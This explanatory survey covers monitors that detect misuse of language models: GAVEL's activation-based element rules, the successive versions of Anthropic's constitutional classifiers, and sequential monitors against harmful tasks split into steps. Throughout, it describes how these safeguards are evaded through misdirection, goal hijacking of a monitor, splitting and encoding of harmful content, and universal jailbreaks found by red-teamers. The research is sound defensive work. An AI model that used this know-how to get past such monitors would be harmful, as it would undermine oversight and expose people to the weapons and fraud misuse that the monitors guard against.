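Each element needs a set of short texts that express it, such as threatening sentences. GPT-4.1 wrote these texts, and the researchers used 300 per element. They told the monitored model to revise each text while thinking about the element, and recorded its activations as it wrote. When the model only read the texts, its activations matched the intended element less well.

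The researchers recorded the output of attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from other tokens, in consecutive middle and later layers. When they trained the detector on a different part of the same layers, average recall across their nine misuse rules fell from 95.5% to 82.3%, and the false-positive rate on harmless background conversations rose from 1.0% to 20.4%.

The detector is a small neural network that processes five tokens at a time and estimates the probability that each element is present. It is *multi-label*, so it can find several elements at once. Although each training text illustrated only one element, 54% of the malicious conversations that GAVEL detected had tokens with more than one element.

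A threshold for each element then turns its probability into "present" or "absent". GAVEL keeps the results in a *presence vector*, a list of ones and zeros with one entry per element:

s(c) = 1 if p(c, i) > τ(c) for at least one token i in the window, and 0 otherwise,

where p(c, i) is the probability of element c at token i and τ(c) is the element's threshold. A rule is a Boolean formula over these entries, built from AND, OR and NOT. When the formula becomes true, GAVEL can stop the model, replace its answer or steer its activations, but the team tested only detection.

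GAVEL therefore counts an element as present if it is detected at any point in the window, and most of its rules require several elements to be present. The window usually covered the whole conversation, so a threat in the second reply and a mention of taxes in the ninth would satisfy a rule that requires both. GAVEL's rules ignore order, unlike the sequence rules in a SIEM system.

### What the tax-scam rule gains and loses

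GAVEL's rule for tax scams requires two elements, a threat and the topic of taxation. Asking how to file a late tax return involves taxation but no threat, so the rule does not fire. If the model poses as a tax official and threatens the user with arrest, both elements are present and the rule fires.

Suppose a service handles a million harmless conversations, of which 20,000 involve taxation and 5,000 include a threat, perhaps in dialogue for a crime novel. If the two are unrelated, 100 conversations have both. The service also handles 100 tax scams. Each detector finds its element in 93% of the scams, independently of the other, and makes no mistakes on the harmless conversations.

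| Rule | Scams flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxation alone | 93 | 20,000 | 1 in 216 |
| Threat alone | 93 | 5,000 | 1 in 55 |
| Either | about 100 | 24,900 | 1 in 251 |
| Both | 86 | 100 | 1 in 2.2 |

Requiring both elements removes at least 98% of the false alarms from either one alone, but the rule misses seven more scams. When the detector misses the threat in a scam, the two entries in the presence vector are the same as for the question about a late return, so the rule gives the same result for both conversations.

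The real gain may be smaller because threats and taxation are related. GAVEL's definition of a threat includes legal and tax consequences, so a helpful explanation of the penalties for late payment could satisfy both conditions.

Rozenfeld and colleagues also offer a continuous score for users who want to adjust a rule's sensitivity. For a rule that requires k elements with probabilities P₁ to Pₖ, the score is the geometric mean

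S = (P₁ · P₂ · … · Pₖ)^(1/k).

If the threat and taxation detectors both return 0.95, the score is 0.95. If the threat detector returns 0.05 instead, the score falls to 0.22, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. One low value reduces the score less in longer rules. With three required elements at 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05, the score is 0.36.

The yes-or-no version discards near misses. With a threshold of 0.5, a threat probability of 0.45 counts as no threat, even if taxation is certain. *PL-Guard* (2026) keeps the probabilities instead. A language model translates a written policy into conditions and rules, neural models estimate a probability for each condition, and a probabilistic logic program combines the probabilities. This would help with near misses, but a conjunction still has a probability close to zero if any of its elements does.

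### Results on nine kinds of misuse

The team tested GAVEL on conversations of 7 to 18 exchanges, using it to monitor the open model Mistral-7B. Each of nine misuse categories had 150 misuse conversations and 500 harmless ones on closely related subjects. For example, the harmless set for racism included historical questions about ethnic groups. The team used 50 of the misuse conversations in each category to choose thresholds and the other 100 for testing.

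The table gives the rules in words. Its figures come from the experiment in which the team compared GAVEL with GPT-4.

| Misuse | Elements the rule requires | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Creating content; a directive to click or provide something, or personal information | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| SQL injection (an attack on databases) | Writing a database query; incorrect query syntax | 0.89 | 0.00 |
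| Reinforcing delusions | Conspiratorial talk; emotional engagement, posing as human or sycophancy | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Anti-LGBTQ content | Creating content; the topic; a threat or hate speech | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Election propaganda | Creating content; electoral politics | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Racist content | Creating content; the topic; a threat or hate speech | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Tax scam | A threat; taxation | 0.86 | 0.00 |
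| Romance scam | Emotional engagement; any directive or a payment tool; building trust or posing as human | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Online-shopping scam | Personal information; a payment tool; any directive | 0.90 | 0.04 |

These recalls are approximate because each category has only 100 test conversations. The tax rule's true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 0.78 to 0.91. The false-positive rates also vary between experiments. For online-shopping scams, the rate is 0.00 in the paper's main comparison, 0.04 in this experiment and 0.14 in the test of different parts of the layers. The tax rule's rate is 0.02 in the main comparison and 0.00 in this experiment.

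GPT-4.1 generated all of these conversations, and GPT-5 checked them. GPT-4.1 also wrote the sentences that trained the element detectors, so GAVEL may do worse on the language of real users and fraudsters. Mistral-7B was apparently processing another model's words in these tests, and its activations could differ when it writes a scam itself.

Rozenfeld and colleagues compared GAVEL with eight other safeguards on all nine categories. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen misuse conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless conversations that the safeguard does not flag.

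| Safeguard | AUC | Balanced accuracy | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Activation classifier for whole categories | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta's moderation model) | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| RepBending (fine-tuning) | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Circuit Breakers (fine-tuning) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
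| CAST (activation directions) | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Google's Perspective (toxicity scores) | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| JBShield (activation analysis) | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.01 |

Most of these comparisons favour GAVEL, because the team wrote its rules for these nine categories, while the moderation services enforce their own policies. OpenAI's service scored 0.50 on five categories: delusions, election propaganda and the three scams. Several of the other methods were designed to make a model refuse, so the team had to adapt them into detectors. At least one of the published figures for Llama Guard on delusional conversations must be wrong. The paper gives an AUC of 0.62, but its other results imply a recall of 0.73 at a false-positive rate of 0.01, which requires an AUC of at least 0.72.

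The most informative comparison is with the activation classifier, which used the same kind of activations as GAVEL but was trained on 1,000 malicious conversations from each category instead of on separate elements. It wrongly flagged 35% of the harmless conversations related to phishing, while GAVEL flagged almost none, and it caught only 62% of the election propaganda.

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) gives another reason to keep the rule outside the detector. Its test set removed the shortcuts that let a detector score well by recognising violations in general, and every low-compute detector then performed at or barely above chance. A probe trained directly on this kind of data reached an AUC of only 0.670. GAVEL applies its rules outside the detector, but it still depends on each element detector responding to its element rather than to something that tends to accompany it.

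### False alarms on ordinary conversation

The near-zero false-positive rates did not carry over to ordinary conversation. Rozenfeld and colleagues ran GAVEL on 1,000 harmless conversations from two public collections. It flagged 8.8% of those from UltraChat, a collection of instructional conversations with a chatbot, and 0.8% of those from DialogSum, a collection of everyday dialogues. The activation classifier flagged fewer, at 3% for UltraChat and 0% for DialogSum.

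If one conversation in 10,000 were misuse and GAVEL caught 94% of the misuse, in line with its average recall, one alarm in 937 would be real at the UltraChat false-alarm rate and one in 86 at the DialogSum rate.

The paper doesn't explain the difference between the two collections, but one reason may be that some rules are broad. The election rule requires only content creation and electoral politics, so a neutral summary of a party's programme also fits it. GPT-4 flagged 30% of the harmless election conversations when given the definitions behind GAVEL's rules, and none without them. GAVEL flagged only 1% to 2% of those conversations, so its detectors probably respond to something narrower than the names of the elements suggest.

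Rozenfeld and colleagues also built a tool that writes elements, rules and training texts from a description of the misuse. On samples from three outside benchmarks, its rules caught 76% of phishing requests, 97% of politically risky content, 91% of racist content and 98% of homophobic content. They published no false-positive rates for these rules, so the high recall may partly come from broad rules that also flag harmless text.

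On one graphics card, Mistral-7B took 31.8 milliseconds per token, and GAVEL added only 0.21 milliseconds and about 150 megabytes of memory. GAVEL was trained on English texts but also worked in other languages. The tax rule's recall was 0.97 in Spanish and 0.98 in Mandarin, higher than the 0.86 in English.

### Conversations altered to avoid detection

On the unaltered conversations, GPT-4 saw only the text and the rule definitions. It caught 94% of the misuse, the same as GAVEL, but its average false-positive rate was higher, at 6% against 1%. The team then altered the misuse conversations in three ways. *Misdirection* surrounds the harmful content with harmless text, *goal hijacking* tries to override the monitor's instructions, and *evasion* makes the conversation more discreet. The table gives average recall over the nine categories.

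| Test | GAVEL | GPT-4 with rule definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Misdirection | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Goal hijacking | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| Evasion | 0.95 | 0.84 |

GPT-4's recall under misdirection fell to zero for tax scams and to 0.12 for delusions. GAVEL was almost unaffected because of how its presence vector is designed. Once the detector finds an element, harmless text can't remove it from a window that covers the whole conversation. Goal hijacking also had little effect on GAVEL because its detector doesn't follow written instructions.

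These two tests therefore measure GPT-4's weaknesses more than GAVEL's. The evasion test comes closer to measuring both, and its results varied by category. GAVEL's recall rose for five categories, including online-shopping scams (from 0.90 to 1.00), and changed by no more than 0.03 for three others. For tax scams it fell from 0.86 to 0.71, so the rule missed about twice as many. GPT-4 caught 91% of the same tax-scam conversations when given the rule definitions and all of them without the definitions.

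In a separate test, a model covertly promoted a medical service while claiming to give unbiased advice. The GAVEL rule required a healthcare topic, either deception or promotion, and either trust-building or role-playing. It caught 182 of 250 such conversations (73%), while GPT-4 caught 24%. This lead is smaller than under misdirection, but here nobody had altered the text to mislead GPT-4. The rule also flagged one of 100 harmless conversations, a sample too small to give a reliable false-positive rate.

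### Is the required element necessary?

Rozenfeld and colleagues concede that a model might behave harmfully without activating the elements a rule requires, and they leave such attacks to future research. They expect these attacks to be difficult because the misuse often depends on those elements. For example, a tax scam frightens its victim into paying, so it may not work without the threat.

Polygraph's designers made a similar argument about the fixed bytes in worms. That argument is easier to check because a researcher can change a byte and see whether the attack still works. A threat is only one way to persuade someone, and Rozenfeld and colleagues chose the elements by thinking through each scenario, without testing which were necessary.

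Their evasion test provides some evidence against the reply. GPT-4 without the rule definitions flagged all the altered tax scams, so the 29% that GAVEL missed were probably still recognisable as scams. GPT-4 did worse with the definitions, which suggests that some of the conversations contained no clear threat. However, the team did not measure whether the altered scams, even if recognisable, would still persuade anyone.

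Researchers could first check records of real scams. If a substantial share of successful tax scams contain no threat, a threat isn't necessary, and the rule needs an alternative, like those in the romance-scam rule. People could also read the conversations that GAVEL missed and mark any threats. Where they find one, the detector failed, and the argument about the attack's purpose doesn't apply. Fraud investigators who don't know GAVEL's result could then judge whether each remaining conversation would be as persuasive as one with a threat. The reply would hold if the conversations without a threat were consistently much less persuasive.

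### Longer conversations

Rozenfeld and colleagues also concede that the window limits their method, and they call for better ways to capture violations that develop slowly or change over time. A presence vector doesn't record whether trust came before a request for money, or whether a threat and a tax question concerned the same matter.

A window that covers the whole conversation also accumulates false detections, as grouping harmless requests does. If two detectors each wrongly found their element in one of every 1,000 five-token segments of harmless text, independently each time, both would make at least one false detection in about 11% of 2,000-token conversations and 75% of 10,000-token ones. GAVEL's results imply a lower error rate per segment, but its test conversations were fairly short.

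Kramár and colleagues measured a similar effect in probes for cyberattack requests. They trained the probes below only on short inputs and tested them on very long ones. The harmless test inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average weighted by learned importance | 87.9% | 0.0% |
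| Sum of several maximums over all tokens | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest weighted average of any ten tokens in a row | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Averaging a probe's scores across tokens dilutes a short harmful passage. Taking the maximum avoids this, but one unusual token can then cause a false alarm. GAVEL's presence vector works like a maximum for each element. Maximums don't have to produce a high false-positive rate, since a smaller version of the probe with several maximums flagged only 7.8% of the harmless inputs. A weighted average over ten tokens is a compromise, because a single token can't easily trigger it but a short harmful passage still can. GAVEL's detector processes five tokens at a time, which may give it some of the same protection.

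A shorter window would collect fewer mistakes but could separate elements that belong together. Even the longest window tested ended with the conversation, so a threat in one conversation and taxation in another would never satisfy the rule.

### Thresholds after a model update

GAVEL's texts and rules can be reused across models, but each new model requires new activation recordings and a newly trained detector. GAVEL does this for Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4B.

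Even an update to the same model can change a detector's false-positive rate. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probe thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the monitored model with an updated version. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, so a developer who checked only the AUC would not have noticed the problem. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts, without any new labels, returned the false-positive rate to its target in all nine cases from the study's first phase.

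Conjunctive rules could magnify such changes. If the false-positive rates of two independent detectors both rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, the share of harmless inputs that triggered both would rise from 0.01% to 2.3%. GAVEL has 23 element thresholds, and an error in one affects every rule that uses that element.

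## Input, output and two-stage classifiers on Claude

Anthropic protects its Claude language models with classifiers that can stop an answer while Claude is still writing it. GAVEL's tests mostly used generated conversations, but paid attackers have spent thousands of hours trying to get past Anthropic's classifiers, and the company has published refusal rates from real user traffic. It has also made several changes to how the classifiers work together and published results for each version.

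### Either classifier can block

A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model so that it answers requests it would normally refuse. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop *universal jailbreaks*, single strategies that work on the vast majority of requests in a dangerous field. They focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Someone without expertise would need many detailed answers to carry out a long technical process, so a jailbreak that works on only one question would help them little.

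Two fine-tuned language models check each exchange. The input classifier scores the prompt, and the output classifier estimates after every token Claude writes whether the complete answer will be harmful. The system uses an any-detector rule, blocking the exchange if either score passes its limit.

Both classifiers learn from a *constitution*, a plain-language list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. A language model writes example requests and answers for each kind, and the developers translate, paraphrase and disguise these examples to produce more. To cover a new danger, they edit the list and generate new examples.

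Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product.

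The researchers also replayed a sample of the testers' prompts. With only Claude's own safety training in place, 14% of the attacks succeeded. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and then adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The output classifier stopped three quarters of the attacks that got past the input classifier, which is the sort of gain an any-detector rule should give.

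A later version, built to block information about chemical weapons, used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. It reduced the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to less than 5%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

### Harm that neither half shows

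Two separate classifiers can still miss harm that lies in the relation between the prompt and the answer, when neither looks harmful alone.

Suppose a school worries that someone will leak an exam question by phone. One monitor hears only the caller and another hears only the person called, and either can raise the alarm. The caller asks which of two textbook chapters is more interesting, and the other person replies "the second". If the two have agreed what the question means, the reply gives away the exam question. Neither monitor has a reason to raise the alarm, because the first heard only small talk and the second heard only two words. If the second monitor were more suspicious, they would just raise the alarm about everyone who says "the second".

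In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported two weaknesses of this general kind in Anthropic's separate input and output classifiers. In the first, an attacker splits harmful information into segments that look harmless, and the model puts it back together. In the second, the model disguises its answer, sometimes so thoroughly that the answer can't be understood without the prompt.

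Sharma and colleagues had foreseen the second problem and trained the input classifier to block prompts that try to set up coded communication. But if the input classifier misses the set-up, the output classifier receives an answer with no visible sign of harm, so having a second detector doesn't help.

The first weakness is slightly different because the input classifier may receive all the segments in one prompt and still fail to recognise what they add up to. Giving a classifier more text to examine at once can't fix that by itself. It helps here because the model often has to reassemble the pieces before it can answer, and the reassembly leaves traces in the answer.

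Disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tried two disguises on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without a disguise, 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. The researchers found the gap between the two disguises more worrying than the average loss was reassuring, because the gap suggests that attackers can find other disguises that reduce accuracy less.

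### Scoring the answer together with the prompt

The fix was an *exchange classifier*, which scores Claude's answer together with the prompt. It first assesses the prompt alone, as the input classifier did. Then, as Claude writes, it scores each new batch of tokens in the context of the whole conversation so far.

The researchers found that their existing input classifier, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, also worked well on whole exchanges, so they used it unchanged and dropped the output classifier. This increased compute use by about 50%, because Haiku now also had to process the answers, which a smaller model had done before.

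Paid testers then attacked both systems, using eight target questions about weapons. The researchers counted a *high-risk vulnerability* whenever a single attack got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave. They found 13 in 695,000 queries to the older system (18.7 per million) and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier (8.8 per million), a drop of slightly more than half. Four of the 13 attacks on the older system got answers to all eight questions, and these took an average of 27 hours by the testers' own estimates. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours.

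Fifteen vulnerabilities is a small sample for this comparison. If the two systems were equally robust, a split at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur by chance about one time in four. The new system also scored answers with a larger model as well as more context, so some of the improvement may come from the larger model. The two systems protected different versions of Claude, although Cunningham and colleagues think this made little difference.

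The exchange classifier's wider context did not increase false alarms, whereas grouping harmless requests did in earlier examples. The researchers set both systems to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, the older system refused 0.073% and the exchange classifier 0.038%. One likely reason is that the exchange classifier makes a single judgement with more information instead of adding up separate flags from a larger unit.

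### The cascade needs two flags

To reduce compute, Cunningham and colleagues first score all traffic with a small exchange classifier. Only the exchanges it flags go on to a more accurate classifier, which is fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and about three times as large.

A refusal now requires a flag from both stages, whereas in 2025 a flag from any one detector was enough. The first stage therefore has to flag generously to avoid missing harmful exchanges. This is acceptable because a wrong flag at that stage uses some extra computation but the user never notices it.

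Suppose the second stage has a recall of 0.95, the first stage costs a third as much per exchange, and the two make errors independently. In the cost column, 1 is the cost of running the second stage on all traffic.

| First stage | First-stage recall | Traffic escalated | Recall of the cascade | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.80 | 1% | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Generous | 0.99 | 10% | 0.94 | 0.43 |
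| None | – | 100% | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The generous setting uses about a quarter more compute than the strict one and recovers almost all the recall that the strict one loses. With either setting, the cascade can't refuse more harmless exchanges than the second stage would alone.

Anthropic's cascade resembled the middle row. The researchers set the first stage to flag the vast majority of examples from their earlier red-teaming, and it escalated about 10% of traffic. Together with newer models and other engineering changes, the cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. The updated second-stage classifier accounted for a factor of three, and everything else for a factor of about 1.8. The first stage used about 77% of the remaining compute because it had to process all traffic.

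Requiring both stages to flag an exchange would usually reduce false alarms, but here it may barely have done so. The cascade refused 0.036% of real traffic, almost the same share as the single exchange classifier. If the second stage alone would have refused about as much as that earlier classifier, then the first stage had also flagged nearly every exchange that the second stage wrongly flagged. That would be unsurprising for two classifiers trained on similar data. The first stage was meant to save computation.

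Testers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, or 8.8 per million, the same rate as for the single exchange classifier. None of the five produced detailed answers to all eight questions. But Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert testers outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The vulnerability rate covers only the paid testers, working under one set of rewards, so it leaves out the jailbreaks that the more skilled group found.

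### Adding scores instead of counting flags

Even a small first-stage model uses a lot of computation if it has to process all traffic. In the final version, Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a probe on Claude's own activations. They estimate that, for a model the size of Google's Gemma 3 27B, a separate four-billion-parameter classifier needs roughly 20,000 times as much computation as a probe.

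Training the probe posed a problem, because each label applies to an entire exchange but the probe has to produce a score at every token. Many harmful exchanges start with a harmless opening, and ordinary training would push up the scores for that opening too. The researchers therefore averaged the probe's raw score over the latest 16 tokens, then weighted each position t in the training loss by

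w(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(s)),

where z is the averaged score and the sum runs over all positions s in the exchange. If three positions have averaged scores of −3, −2 and 4, the last gets 99.7% of the weight. In a harmful exchange, the harmless opening then hardly affects training. In a harmless exchange, nearly all of the penalty falls on the probe's most confident mistakes, which is appropriate because a single confident mistake can interrupt an answer. As in Google's probes, averaging keeps one odd token from having this effect.

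On about 7,000 stored attack exchanges, the probe missed fewer attacks than the small first-stage classifier and only slightly more than the classifier based on Haiku 4.5, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The probe's scores were less correlated with the Haiku classifier's scores than the small classifier's were, and combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than combining the two classifiers. As with the malware detectors, using different representations of the same input seems to make errors more independent.

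The final system runs the probe on everything and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku classifier. It then adds their scores:

z = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier).

Each score is a *logit*, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the estimated probability of harm. Suppose the refusal threshold is z = 0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5. If the probe's estimate is 0.9 and the classifier's is 0.2, the logits are 2.20 and −1.39, and the weighted sum z is 0.58. The system refuses, although a rule that required both estimates to exceed 0.5 would let the answer continue. If the classifier's estimate falls to 0.05, z is −0.12 and the answer continues.

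For escalated exchanges, the system compares the sum of the probe's and classifier's scores with a threshold, a rule similar to Polygraph's Bayes signatures. This removes the main weakness of a conjunctive rule, because an attacker who gets a low score from the classifier may still fail if the probe's score is high enough. But the escalation step is still conjunctive, so an attacker who can reliably keep the probe's score low defeats the system.

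The design therefore depends on how hard the probe is to evade. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that an attacker can manipulate a model's final output much more easily than its internal representations. The stored attacks can't settle this because nobody designed them to evade the probe. Attacks on the complete system provide better evidence. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours' work. No attack got the system to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

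### Comparing the four versions

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Relative cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 8.8 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then combined scores | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

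The clearest progress is in reducing computation. The final system uses about a fortieth as much as the single exchange classifier, and Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

The robustness figures only partly support a ranking. The three systems that score whole exchanges had a combined 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. If all four systems were equally robust, a result at least this favourable to the three would occur by chance about one time in 22. The counts are too small to rank these three against each other. For example, at the cascade's rate, the final system's 198,000 attempts would have produced one vulnerability or none almost half the time.

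Anthropic also changed the testing conditions for the last two systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave testers sample questions with the grading criteria. These changes probably made the testers more effective, so the later systems may be better than their rates suggest.

The refusal rates also need careful comparison. Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% as an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%, which was the increase in refusals that the 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers caused on a small sample of conversations. The final system's rate is about a third lower than that of the separate classifiers in the table, but higher than the rates of both intermediate systems.

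Still, a 0.05% refusal rate is low for a system with such a sensitive first stage. Out of a million exchanges, the probe escalates about 55,000 and the system refuses about 500. The researchers measured this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, with the classifiers running alongside the model.

Accurate classifiers also help less if the surrounding software fails. During the 2025 tests, one report appeared to show a universal jailbreak until the researchers discovered that a bug was releasing up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Cunningham and colleagues had similar problems and now recommend testing the system end to end.

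### Safeguards on the 2026 models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the same two-stage design for cybersecurity. A probe screens all traffic and escalates whatever it flags as related to cybersecurity. A separate language model's verdict, combined with the probe's, then determines whether to block the conversation.

Here the first stage detects the subject of cybersecurity, which is broader than signs of harm. That should make it harder to evade, since an attacker would have to keep traces of cybersecurity out of the model's activations while the model works on a cybersecurity task. The second stage must then separate attackers from the many programmers and security staff who raise the same subject.

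Anthropic has made false alarms less disruptive in another way. On most interfaces, when Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. This makes it more acceptable to flag requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic does deliberately, calling the extra strictness a *safety margin*.

Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, its largest safety margin up to that point. Amazon researchers nevertheless found a way to prompt the model into identifying software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the bypass gave access only to routine defensive work inside the safety margin, and less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and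 debugging.

The margin was even wider in biology. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked, so people asking about lab results or symptoms got answers from a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to specify harmless uses in detail, then retrained the classifier. In testing, this cut biology requests diverted to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement doesn't include recall for either version, so it doesn't show whether the change reduced detection.

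Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but more than those on Claude Opus 5. Anthropic judges them extremely difficult, though not impossible, to jailbreak. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, rates that model's cyber safeguards as comparably robust and reports that they also have a temporarily wider safety margin. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the newest model for general use, Claude Fable 5.2, also has strong cyber and biology safeguards. Vetted organisations can apply for the same model under the name Mythos 5.2.

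The 0.05% refusal rate doesn't apply to these models. It came from classifiers for weapons-related content on Sonnet 4.5. The newer classifiers cover subjects that are much more ordinary, and they have wider margins. Their training data also differ. For the cyber classifiers on Fable 5.1, Anthropic gave extra weight to long tasks that the model carries out over many steps, because it considers these the main route to widespread abuse.

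## Harmful tasks divided into steps within one conversation

A user can ask for help with a harmful task one step at a time. If a safeguard evaluates each request alone, every step may pass, because the harm comes from combining the steps. Anthropic's exchange classifiers reduce this problem by scoring each answer in the context of the conversation so far. Similarly, a *sequential monitor* evaluates all the requests so far together each time a new one arrives, and it stops the conversation if their joint purpose looks harmful enough.

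Suppose a monitor rates suspicion from 1 to 10 and flags anything rated 7 or more. Two users each send five requests, and only one user has a harmful goal.

| Request | Harmful task: request alone | Harmful task: all requests so far | Harmless task: request alone | Harmless task: all requests so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
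| 5 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 2 |

No request scores above 3 on its own, so a monitor that judges requests separately lets all ten through. The sequential monitor flags the harmful task at the fourth request, before the user has everything.

Adding up the separate scores would not have the same effect, since the total is 12 for both users. The system in *SafeDream* (2026) adds up risk scores from successive turns, using the cumulative sum test that Javed and Paxson applied to failed logins. This works when the turns of an attack score slightly higher than ordinary ones. When they don't, the total can't distinguish attacks from other conversations. For example, *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports that a monitor of this kind flagged 12.1% of successful attacks and 15.1% of the other conversations.

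There is a limit to what any monitor can learn from a single request. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, applies a classical result from statistics to monitors of AI systems. Let P₀ be the distribution of what the monitor sees in harmless cases, and P₁ the distribution in harmful ones. The monitor's balanced accuracy is at most

½ + ½ · TV(P₀, P₁),

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of observations. Suppose a certain kind of wording appears in 10% of harmless requests and in 30% of the steps of harmful tasks, and the two groups are otherwise alike. Then TV is 0.2, and no monitor that reads one request at a time can have a balanced accuracy above 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. If the steps are indistinguishable from ordinary requests, TV is zero and a more capable monitor does no better. Earlier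 requests can raise the limit. They can't lower it, because a monitor could always ignore them.

### A small model that rereads the requests

In *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on DecomposedHarm, a collection of 4,634 tasks they created. The tasks include questions, image requests, and work for *agents*, which are language models that can take actions such as searching the web or sending e-mail. Each task has a version divided into harmless-looking steps. Attacks using these versions succeeded against GPT-4o 87% of the time on average.

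The monitor is a small language model with a carefully written prompt. It reads the user's requests so far, estimates the probability that they serve a harmful goal, and stops the conversation when the estimate crosses a threshold. Its defence success rate was 93%, higher than that of Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, and it cut cost by 90% and delay by 50%. Small models did best when the prompt included worked examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning. Chen and colleagues conclude that such monitors make it "surprisingly easy" to guard against divided tasks.

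The savings must come mainly from the size of the model, because rereading greatly increases the amount of text a monitor processes. In a conversation of 30 equally long messages, a monitor that judges each message alone reads 30 messages, while one that rereads everything after each new message reads the equivalent of 465, more than 15 times as much. The ratio grows with the length of the conversation.

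The 93% also depends on the scoring. DecomposedHarm counts a harmful conversation as caught if the first flag comes no later than the step at which the goal becomes achievable (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*). A flag on the first request gets full credit, however little evidence that request contains. A monitor that flagged every user immediately would therefore catch every attack by this measure, so the defence rate means little without a false-positive rate.

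### Unrelated requests mixed in

Chen and colleagues also mixed many unrelated tasks into the divided ones and attacked their monitors with automated red teaming. They report that the monitors remained robust, but Pramod and colleagues cite the same work as showing that mixing in harmless tasks makes the harmful ones harder to recognise.

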